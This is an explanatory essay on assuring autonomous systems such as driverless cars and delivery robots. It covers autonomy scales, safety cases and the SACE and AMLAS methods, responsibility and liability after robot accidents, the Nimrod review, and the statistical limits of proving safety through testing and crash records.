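# Assurance, machine agency and accountability in high-stakes autonomous systems

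## What does it mean to assure an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, some missiles, and software agents that write code or book travel. Assuring such a system means producing evidence and arguments that justify confidence in a stated property, most often safety. Engineers have done this for decades with railways, aircraft and medical devices. Philosophers and lawyers have joined them because a machine that selects its own actions can hurt someone even though no person chose the harmful act.

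The subject raises three questions: whether people can trust how the system behaves, whether it acts in its own right or is an elaborate tool, and who is accountable for the result. Answering one does not settle the others. A robot may be entirely trustworthy without being an agent in any interesting sense, and a company may owe compensation for an accident that none of its engineers could have foreseen.

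Assurance provides confidence in a system, but not a guarantee. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, describes two sources of that confidence, which are how a team built the system and how the finished system performs. The guide also tells assurers to look for evidence against the system, and adds that anyone who finds none has probably not looked hard enough. Engineers usually set out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment.

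### Degrees of autonomy

An airliner's autopilot holds the altitude and heading the pilot has set. It can run for hours without anyone touching the controls, but it decides very little, and the pilot sits next to it. A driverless taxi is given only a destination. It has to choose its lane and speed, which gap in traffic to take and when to give way, among people who behave unpredictably.

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until a target appears. With some models, an operator confirms each strike; others can attack whatever matches a stored signature, such as a radar's emissions. Nearly all the difficulty is in the decision to strike, which cannot be reversed. A software agent, built on a large language model with access to tools, has no body but may have the widest range of tasks of the four systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military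 Command and Control* (2026) covers military command systems in which the operator supplies an objective but doesn't specify how to reach it.

There is no good way to say which of these four systems is the most autonomous, because they differ in several ways at once. Engineers have still long ranked systems on a single scale. The best known is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) presents alongside a similar scale for AI systems. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions while a driver stays ready to take over. At Level 4, it needs no driver within the conditions it is designed for, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

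*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ladder with eight scales. They cover how much of the design people left unspecified, how well the system adapts, how broad and how deep its tasks are, how varied and how changeable its surroundings are, how far it runs without human intervention, and how far it runs without human oversight. Each scale has six levels, giving about 1.7 million (6⁸) combinations, many of which a single ladder would lump together.

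Ladders also have a practical problem. A higher level looks riskier but can be safer. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) points out that cars around Level 3 may be more dangerous than cars at Level 4 or 5, because people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs them and at taking over when it suddenly does.

For software agents the degree of autonomy is largely something the developer picks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches, and treat the level as a design decision separate from what the agent is capable of. The same model can ask before every payment or before none. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the two mixed cases: an agent with few tools and no supervision, and an agent with many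 tools that keeps checking back with its user. (It uses "agency" for the breadth of those tools, which is much narrower than what philosophers mean by the word.)

McDermid and colleagues attribute the difficulty of assuring newer autonomous systems to two features besides their independence from people. These systems work in complex, changing surroundings that they can observe only in part, and they pursue objectives that nobody can state in full. The instruction "Drive from York to London", for example, leaves out almost everything that matters, and a human driver fills in the rest without noticing. Independence from people does not by itself make assurance hard. The Docklands Light Railway in London has long run trains without drivers and has a good safety record, with barriers to keep people off the track and a signalling system to control the traffic. Dstl similarly distinguishes autonomy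 from automation by the ability to respond to situations that no one programmed or anticipated. People want autonomous systems for this ability, but it also makes the systems' behaviour hard to predict.

### Safety and reliability

A reliable system performs its specified function consistently, while a safe one does not expose people to unacceptable harm. A system can have either property without the other.

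Reliability and safety are different properties. A driverless taxi whose software enters a junction on every green light could run for years without a fault, but it is unsafe if it also enters when a fire engine is coming through on red. No component has failed in that case; whoever wrote the specification did not account for fire engines. A delivery robot that halts on the pavement whenever it meets anything unfamiliar is safe but unreliable if it completes only one delivery in five. Dstl remarks that systems that spend most of their time stopped are not much use. Stopping is also safe only in the right place, since a stationary car in the middle lane of a motorway endangers other traffic.

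The car industry has separate standards for the two kinds of harm. According to *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), the main functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers only harm caused by malfunctions. A companion standard, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm caused by vehicles like the taxi, which do exactly what their designers specified.

A hazard is a source of harm, or a condition that can lead to it, such as a robot standing on a crossing while traffic has right of way. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. How much risk is tolerable depends on exposure, meaning how many copies of the system run and for how long. If a robot causes one serious injury per million operating hours, ten robots that each work 1,000 hours a year will cause an average of one injury per century. Ten thousand of the same robots, each working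 3,000 hours a year, will cause an average of thirty injuries a year, so the larger fleet needs far stronger evidence of safety.

Engineers check a system through verification, which tests whether it meets its specification, and validation, which tests whether that specification describes what is actually needed. A system can pass verification and still fail validation if its specification is wrong.

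A claim that an autonomous system is safe holds only within an operating domain, meaning the places, weather, traffic and tasks the claim covers. Good performance on American interstates is little evidence that a self-driving car would be safe on British country lanes. Designers also have to plan for the limits of that domain, because systems stray outside it and there may be no person on hand to take over when they do.

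### What changes when a component learns from data

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a loop. The system senses its surroundings, interprets the raw signals to work out what is there, decides what to do, and acts, which changes the surroundings for the next pass. Engineers can write the interpretation and decision steps as explicit rules or fit them to data. The example of a robot at a pedestrian light shows how much this choice matters.

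Suppose a robot must not enter a crossing on red. Conventional safety engineering breaks a requirement like this into smaller ones until each corresponds to a few lines of code, such as an instruction to hold the brakes unless the signal variable is green. An inspector can read those lines, trace them to the requirement and check that nothing else in the program overrides them.

But something has to set the signal variable from a camera image, and nobody can write out rules for how a red light looks on every street and in every kind of weather. So engineers collect thousands of labelled pictures and fit a neural network to them. The pictures take the place of the detailed specification. An inspector can no longer trace the requirement through to the code, because the network contains a great many fitted numbers and no line about red lights. A network that fails a test is also harder to repair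 than ordinary code, because there is no faulty line to look for and it may be quite unclear what to change.

The loss function, the formula that scores errors during training, also defines some of what the old specification used to define. If it penalizes all mistakes equally, mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph sign counts as no worse than a harmless confusion between two other signs.

An accident in Estonia shows the other half of the problem, the open environment. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot rolled onto a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A city bus braked hard and hit it, and up to nine passengers were injured. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, the company said the robot misread the signal because of the lighting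 at night, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up.

None of these is unusual, and an engineer could have put any of them on a list of things to test. But such a list has no natural end, and the combinations multiply faster than anyone can write them down. If Starship's account is right, the rule about red lights may have worked correctly on a wrong input. For the time being, the company routed its robots away from the junction, which shrank the operating domain. This is a standard remedy, but it removes some of the function that people wanted from the system.

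Burton and colleagues call the distance between what designers intend and what they manage to specify the "semantic gap". They trace it to the open environment, the complexity of the system itself, and the system taking over judgements that people used to make, such as whether to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. They argue that machine learning only moves the difficulty, even though it does without the written specification. In their illustration, a network gives an object in one video frame an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives a 26% probability for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. The designers no longer have to specify what a pedestrian looks like, but they have to show that what the network learned matches what they meant, and for that they need some independent idea of what they meant.

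### Responsibility for a broken wrist

Suppose a delivery robot approaches a woman crouching on a pavement to tie her shoe. Its training pictures included few people crouching, and its classifier labels her a litter bin. The robot passes too close, and she falls and breaks her wrist. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) covers a similar real dispute, a suit against Starship by a parking attendant who alleges that one of its robots knocked her down in 2023.

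"Who is responsible?" can mean several things here. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them using a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The broadest sense is causal responsibility. Something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The robot's path, the thin training data, the manager's choice of a narrow pavement and the woman's shoelace were all causes in this sense. A headline such as *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026), about the Tallinn crash, is a claim about causal responsibility and does not establish who, if anyone, is to blame.

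Moral responsibility requires more. Under Porter and colleagues' conditions, a person must have been a cause of the harm, able to choose otherwise, and in a position to foresee the consequences. An engineer who noticed the missing pictures and shipped the robot anyway meets all three conditions, but one who joined the company a week before the accident does not.

Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It always runs between parties, a point that *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on military teams of people and machines, takes from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI: the useful question is whom one is responsible to. The delivery company may owe the police or a regulator an explanation even if it turns out that nobody there did anything wrong. (Porter and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for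 cases in which someone deserves blame.)

Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished. It comes in two main forms, and the same wrist injury can lead to different results under each. Under fault-based liability, of which negligence is the usual example in common-law countries, the injured woman must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of a reasonable operator or maker, that this caused her injury, and that the duty covers that kind of injury. She loses if the company tested as carefully as anyone could ask.

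Burton and colleagues explain that Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability, which means a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product whether or not it was negligent. Careful testing is therefore not a defence in itself. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, which under the Act means less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. This is difficult because it is unclear, for example, how safe people are entitled to expect a pavement robot to be around someone who is crouching. A court may also be reluctant to call the robot defective if it met every applicable safety standard.

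### Where the three questions meet

A good assurance record shows who claimed what, when, and on what evidence. In the case of the wrist, somebody signed a statement that the classifier recognised pedestrians well enough for use on pavements, and cited a set of test pictures. An investigator who has the record can check whether those pictures included crouching people, and so work out what the engineers could have foreseen, which matters for both moral responsibility and negligence. The record may help the company as easily as the victim, since thorough work that missed something obscure is a decent defence against a charge of carelessness.

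Whether a machine has agency affects who counts as one of the parties. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that, after the Tallinn crash, the city's transport company alleged that the robot had driven away and said that leaving the scene without meeting a participant's legal obligations may be an offence. Starship answered that its telemetry showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes. If the transport company is right about the facts, whose offence would it be?

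Porter and colleagues hold that the fault could not be the robot's. AI systems are not legal persons, and on their view they are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. They mark a machine's "decisions*" and "actions*" with an asterisk to distinguish them from a person's. If they are right, an inquiry has to look for fault among the people and firms behind the robot. Others set different standards for agency, and if a machine met a demanding enough standard, it too might have done wrong. The company might still have to pay, much as an employer pays for an employee's negligence.

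So whoever judges an accident needs an answer about agency to know whom to question, and an assurance record to check what those people say. Even with both, there may be no person who meets the conditions for blame, although the harm seems to call for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they disagree about whether such gaps exist.

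## How does a safety case argue that a system is safe enough?

A safety case is often the assurance record that investigators ask for after an accident. Engineers break its main claim, that the system is safe enough, into smaller claims until a test result or an analysis can support each one directly. Regulators in defence, aviation and healthcare often want to see a safety case before approving a system.

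### The parts of the argument

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram, using a format called Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) that York researchers devised in the 1990s. The main claim, or "goal", is at the top, and lines lead down from it to smaller goals and finally to evidence. The table shows what the parts might look like for a delivery robot that must not cross the road on red.

| Part | Shape in GSN | Example |
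|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The robot does not enter a crossing on a red signal |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately that it reads the signal correctly and that it obeys what it reads |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Crossings with signals in central Tallinn, by day and night |
| Assumption | Oval with an A | The signals on the route are working |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Results of a test on labelled pictures of signals at night |

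The strategy explains why the smaller claims together support the larger one. The context defines what the claim covers. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it, so it is a good place to look for weaknesses. If a signal fails, the argument in the table no longer applies.

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) traces Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of informal argument. A safety case in this style gives reasons to believe the main claim rather than a proof of it, and new evidence can overturn those reasons. The argument can also be bad even if the diagram is tidy.

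### Safe inside the operating domain and outside it

York researchers have also written a method for building safety cases for autonomous systems. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) start from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They split this into the claims that the system is safe inside its operating domain and that it remains safe if it leaves that domain. The method has eight stages, and the July 2026 version mainly revises the last.

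In Stage 1, engineers define what the machine does by itself, where, and in what situations. For example, a robot might carry parcels around an office. People load it, so loading is not one of its autonomous capabilities. Its operating domain includes walls and doors, and the engineers have to record what the walls are made of because some sensors cannot detect translucent material. But they cannot record everything, since each new detail multiplies the combinations they must analyse later.

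In Stage 2, the engineers search for hazardous scenarios one decision at a time. When something lies in the robot's path, the robot can carry on, slow down, steer around it or stop. The engineers combine each option with what is actually in the corridor and what the robot has detected there. If the robot has not detected a real object, carrying on leads to a collision. Stopping may also be hazardous, because a stationary robot can block the way.

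In Stage 3 the engineers write rules for the whole system that would reduce these dangers enough. They may also define a smaller operating domain for use after a fault. A passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors, for example, could continue at low speed to a safe place. In Stage 4 they divide the rules among the system's parts. A rule that a car must keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front leads to separate requirements on its sensors and brakes, and someone has to check that meeting them all still satisfies the original rule.

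In Stage 5, the engineers examine the design, including its backups. Two identical cameras can fail in the same glare, so a useful backup has to differ from the component it replaces. In Stage 6, they look for dangers that the design itself introduces. They find that the office robot's object detector may miss a translucent wall, so they add a different type of sensor.

Stage 7 addresses the claim about what happens outside the operating domain. The system has to recognise that it is leaving the domain, follow a plan that keeps the risk low, and make the transition safely. For example, a farm robot whose domain includes rain but not snow has to decide what to do about sleet. A drone that can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h might use 12 km/h as its limit to allow for slow or inaccurate sensors. Handing control to a person may not help in time. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers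 can need about 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an autonomous car.

Stage 8 supplies evidence that the system meets its requirements, through testing, simulation or formal verification (mathematical proof). Tests on the real machine cover only some of the situations it will face. A proof can cover every situation in a model of the machine, but the model may not match the machine itself. Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to use proof only together with testing.

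A SACE safety case depends on a definition of "sufficiently safe" that SACE does not supply. Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone has already settled the definition, and they leave that to separate guidance. They do show how hard the question is. The Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. The engineers who judge a risk acceptable are also often not exposed to it themselves. A SACE safety case can therefore be sound at every step and still rest on a standard that the public would reject.

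### From a missed stop sign to a test score

SACE covers the whole system but not how engineers build each component. York has a companion method, AMLAS, for components that learn from data. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain its six stages in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, using the example of a detector that finds traffic signs in video from a self-driving car. Their figures are illustrative, but they show how engineers can turn a danger on the road into a number they can test against.

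The danger is that the car misses a stop sign, drives into a junction and hits someone. In Stage 1 the engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing it with a careful and competent driver. They then estimate how many stop signs the car will encounter in that distance. If the limit were one miss and the car encountered 200 signs, it could miss no more than one in 200.

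The engineers also consider how many video frames the car needs to recognise a sign, and how much distance it needs to brake gently on a bad road. Paterson and colleagues conclude that the detector must correctly detect any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. False reports of a stop sign must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, because needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. The detector must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because the car may otherwise obey a sign meant for another road.

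At 30 mph, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so a camera recording 30 frames a second would give the detector about 180 chances to find a sign. The car would almost never miss a sign if each frame were an independent attempt, but low sun or an overhanging branch can spoil one frame after another. It therefore matters that the 95% applies to each sign rather than to each frame. A detector that found 19 out of 20 signs in every frame showing them, and the twentieth in none, would be right in 95% of all frames but would miss one sign in 20, ten times the limit of one in 200.

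Stage 2 turns these requirements into a measure that machine-learning engineers use. The detector draws boxes around objects, and its usual score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. The score combines how many real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how well its boxes fit. Paterson and colleagues require at least 0.90. This step could easily lose part of the original requirements, because the score is an average over many signs and measures the overlap of boxes instead of metres on the road. The engineers therefore have to show that a detector with a score of 0.90 meets the three earlier requirements.

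A detector can also have a good average and still work badly in one kind of weather. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the same 0.90 across a range of conditions, with four settings each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage. These make 1,728 combinations. Stage 3, on data, requires pictures of every combination that can occur. In the example, the engineers have too few pictures of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. Their pictures come from Germany, so they remove signs that British roads do not have.

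In Stage 4 the developers train many versions of the detector, choose one, and record their reasons. Several versions may meet the requirements, but one may miss fewer signs while another raises fewer false alarms. Stage 5 tests the chosen version on deliberately hard pictures that its developers did not use, such as one of a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. In the illustrative result, the score falls below 0.90 once the fog setting passes 0.5. If the car never meets thicker fog in normal use, the engineers can argue that the detector passes. But 0.5 is a setting in a mathematical model of fog, so someone still has to work out how far a driver could see on a real road at that setting.

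In stage 6, the engineers move the detector into the car. The car's smaller computer may store the network's numbers less precisely, which can make the detector worse, so they repeat their tests on that computer. They also plan how to monitor the detector in use.

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for components that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. They describe how to define precise measures for safety requirements as an open question. So although an inspector can check whether the detector reaches 0.90, it is harder to say why 0.90 is enough.

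### Benefit, fairness and consent

A robotaxi service could meet all its safety requirements and still be unfair. Suppose it made travel much safer for its passengers and slightly more dangerous for cyclists. Total injuries might fall, but the cyclists would have a reasonable complaint.

PRAISE, the ethics argument in Porter and colleagues' 2022 paper, addresses such complaints. Its main claim is that using a system in a given setting is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably object. Four claims support it: the system benefits the people it affects, does them no unjustified harm, respects their autonomy, and shares its benefits and burdens fairly. Transparency about the system and the assurance process supports these four claims.

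Consent, which falls under autonomy, is difficult to apply to a robotaxi because pedestrians, unlike passengers, cannot opt out of sharing the street with it. The company would have to explain why pedestrians could not reasonably object, perhaps because the service makes the streets safer for them too.

It is hard to say who should decide which objections are reasonable. Porter and colleagues want the affected people to help write and check each ethics case, and they warn against filling in the template mechanically. This helps, but it does not show a company what to do when cyclists and passengers disagree. The company can't resolve that disagreement by testing, the way it can find out whether a detector recognizes a sign.

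*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines the ethical and technical arguments. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The argument weighs safety against other concerns such as privacy and equity, connects social and ethical claims to technical ones, and builds on established safety practice. PRAISE provides the ethical part, SACE covers the whole system, and AMLAS covers learned components. The combination lets engineers argue for the definition of "sufficiently safe" that SACE takes as given.

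### Who requires a safety case for automated driving

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctions, already calls for a safety case. UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, was written for autonomous products. It calls for a safety case and an independent assessment but sets no pass mark for driving performance. Much of it prompts developers to consider hazards and mistakes they may have overlooked. It is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding.

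The United Nations went further on 24 June 2026, when its vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance after release. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human, though demonstrating this statistically can take an enormous number of miles. The rules don't cover ordinary driver-assistance systems.

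The safety case is central to this approach. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, contrasts it with a single performance threshold. A co-chair of the drafting group said that the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report on the website GlobalAutoRegs.

The rules come in two legal forms. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which governments that support it must bring into their own law. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, a group that does not include the United States or China. Regulation 185 is not yet in force and cannot take effect before late January 2027, because the UN's treaty office received the text only on 28 July and a notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months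 to object. That is later than UN News reported in June, before the notice, when it said the new framework should take effect in about a month.

Regulators still have to work out how to judge the safety cases they receive. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists testing a safety case's suitability among the topics needing further work in the next phase. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026), an engineering paper on automated driving, proposes checking how well the evidence supports each claim before judging the case as a whole. The question also applies beyond cars. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that leading AI developers have taken up safety cases too.

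### Confirmation bias and the loss of a Nimrod

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, in which people who set out to show that something is true tend to notice the evidence for it and overlook the evidence against it. A team that has to support the claim "the system is safe" will look for evidence that fits. It may stop once each part of the argument has some support, even though a failed test would be the most useful evidence.

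The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

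The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared with the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave thought that preparing it had been the best chance to find the flaw. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for more than 30 years. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and Haddon-Cave thought the work had become a paperwork exercise. The Nimrod example shows that a team can produce a large safety case without seriously asking whether the aircraft is dangerous, though not that safety cases are bound to fail, since Haddon-Cave blamed poor work and bad management as well as the assumption of safety.

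One remedy is independent review. SACE calls for a reviewer from outside the design work, who for high-risk systems may need to come from another organisation. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had approved the work without examining it properly. Besides working for a different organisation, a reviewer needs time, access and the power to refuse approval.

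Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose a different remedy in their method, Assurance 2.0. Engineers write down specific reasons why the claims in a safety case might be false, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "defeaters". For the stop-sign detector, a defeater might be that the test pictures include few signs behind branches. The engineers must then answer the doubt with evidence, change the claim, or admit that the doubt remains. This makes it harder to ignore a known problem. It helps less with problems nobody has thought of, and a team that believes its system is "safe anyway" may not try very hard to think of defeaters.

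SACE also calls for confidence arguments, which explain why particular items in the safety argument deserve trust. A black square in the diagram marks each item that has one. A list of hazards, for example, needs an argument that the list is complete. If the Nimrod team had needed to defend its hazard list in this way, it would have struggled to explain the open and unclassified entries. However, the same people may write both the safety argument and the confidence argument, and overlook the same problems in each.

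Some researchers have tried to quantify confidence in a safety case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these techniques in 2017 and showed that they can produce implausible results. They also found that the techniques' inventors usually offered an example with a sensible-looking answer rather than an experiment. For now, a reader has to judge the doubts about a safety case one by one.

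### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

There is very little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Even in Britain's offshore oil industry, their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry led Britain to require safety cases for offshore installations. Britain also gave offshore safety to a new regulator, and oil companies changed their equipment and working practices. A clear fall in accidents after that would still not show how much the safety cases had contributed, because no similar group of platforms made all the other changes without adopting safety cases.

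Major accidents are also rare, so any comparison takes a long time. Researchers have instead mostly studied what engineers think of safety cases. Many engineers say that writing one made them find gaps or explain decisions they had taken for granted. These reports are useful, but engineers who have spent months on a safety case are not the best judges of whether it prevented an accident.

The evidence for AMLAS is similar. Researchers, including some who developed the method, have applied it to an emergency braking system for cars, a wildfire alarm and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues treat these studies as some evidence that the method is usable, and describe the braking study as independent. None of the studies compares accident rates with and without AMLAS. The most informative case is a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment,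 a hazard emerged that the designers had not identified: the software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team then reopened its hazard analysis. The original safety case did not cover this hazard, but it gave the team a record of its assumptions and of what now had to change.

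## How much can testing and operating records show?

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from running the system, either in tests or in ordinary use. Running a detector past a few thousand stop signs will expose a common failure, such as missing one sign in 200. But this method works badly for rare failures, and fatal crashes are very rare per mile.

### The limit on a clean record

If a car has the same small probability p of a failure in every mile, the probability that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). By convention, engineers rule out values of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so after n miles without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per mile.

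A delivery robot that has made 300 crossings without entering on red might still enter on red once in every 100 crossings. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 crossings are too few to tell.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the American research organisation RAND. In 2013 about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

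Even one death would change the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n and raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement over human drivers would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

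A larger fleet collects miles faster. Kalra (2016) calculated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. But a regulator needs the evidence before deciding whether to allow 10,000 cars on the road.

The bound also assumes that the roads and software stay the same and that the system behaves in use as it did during testing, which is doubtful for some AI models.

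### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's target for the most serious failures is much stricter, usually about one per billion flight hours. By the same rule, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets it. That would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on 1,000 computers.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli examined several possible shortcuts for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to measure how quickly a program improves as testers remove its bugs, and to extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, the chance that one program would fail on a given input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. When Butler and Finelli extended that trend to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, they found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs and that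 finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. This can work for a system that receives one input a day, because a test lasting a tenth of a second replaces a day of use. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so this approach saves little time.

Engineers can also run two separately written programs side by side. If each failed once in 100,000 hours, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. But programmers who work from the same specification may make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli argued that no practical experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates.

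Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

### Ways round the limit

Simulation lets developers concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in every million miles, and the car hits the pedestrian in one of every 1,000 simulations of this event. The situation then contributes an estimated one collision per billion miles, a rate that would take billions of miles to measure on the road. The estimate is reliable only if the simulated pedestrians and sensors behave like real ones and the developers know how often people step out from behind vans. A total collision rate calculated this way also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate.

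In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for, and it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found dangerous situations they had not known about. Testing is much better at exposing a bad system than at certifying a very good one, because a bad system fails often enough to measure.

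Developers can also count events that are more common than the harm they care about, such as near misses or minor collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) did this for 6.1 million miles that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven with safety drivers on board. That mileage was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but not in the rate of serious ones.

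This assumes that minor and serious collisions rise and fall together. Waymo's later figures suggest that they may not do so in proportion. About 6% of injury crashes in the human benchmark involve a serious injury or a death, compared with fewer than 2% of Waymo's. In this case, relying on minor crashes overstated the danger of the cars, but it would understate the danger of a system that avoided minor crashes and occasionally failed at high speed.

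Engineers usually have some evidence about a self-driving car before it drives its first mile, from earlier versions, its design process or formal proof about some of its parts. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior evidence with the driving record, but the ordinary method needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less, such as a statement that engineers are 90% sure the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

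In this example, the least favourable set puts the 90% at exactly a tenth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate. If H is the human rate, the odds that the car is at least as safe as people after n miles without a death are 9 × e^(0.9nH). These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. (A Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief in the claim, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.) But engineers who were only 50% sure at the start would need about 300 million miles, so their prior evidence would not have reduced the mileage. The reduction therefore depends on whether the 90% was justified, and the driving record is too short to check that.

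### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the largest public record of driving without a person at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by company researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from reports the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. They based their human benchmarks on police crash records and mileage estimates for the same places, types of road and types of vehicle.

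The benchmark counts vehicles involved in crashes, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two vehicles have crashed, which is one per 100 miles. Waymo's rate also counts vehicles, so comparing it with human crashes per mile would make the robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are.

Kusano and colleagues found significantly lower rates of crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of crashes with injuries was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and the rate of crashes with an airbag deployment was 91% lower (76% to 98%). Rates of injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly lower. None of the 11 crash types had a significantly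 higher rate.

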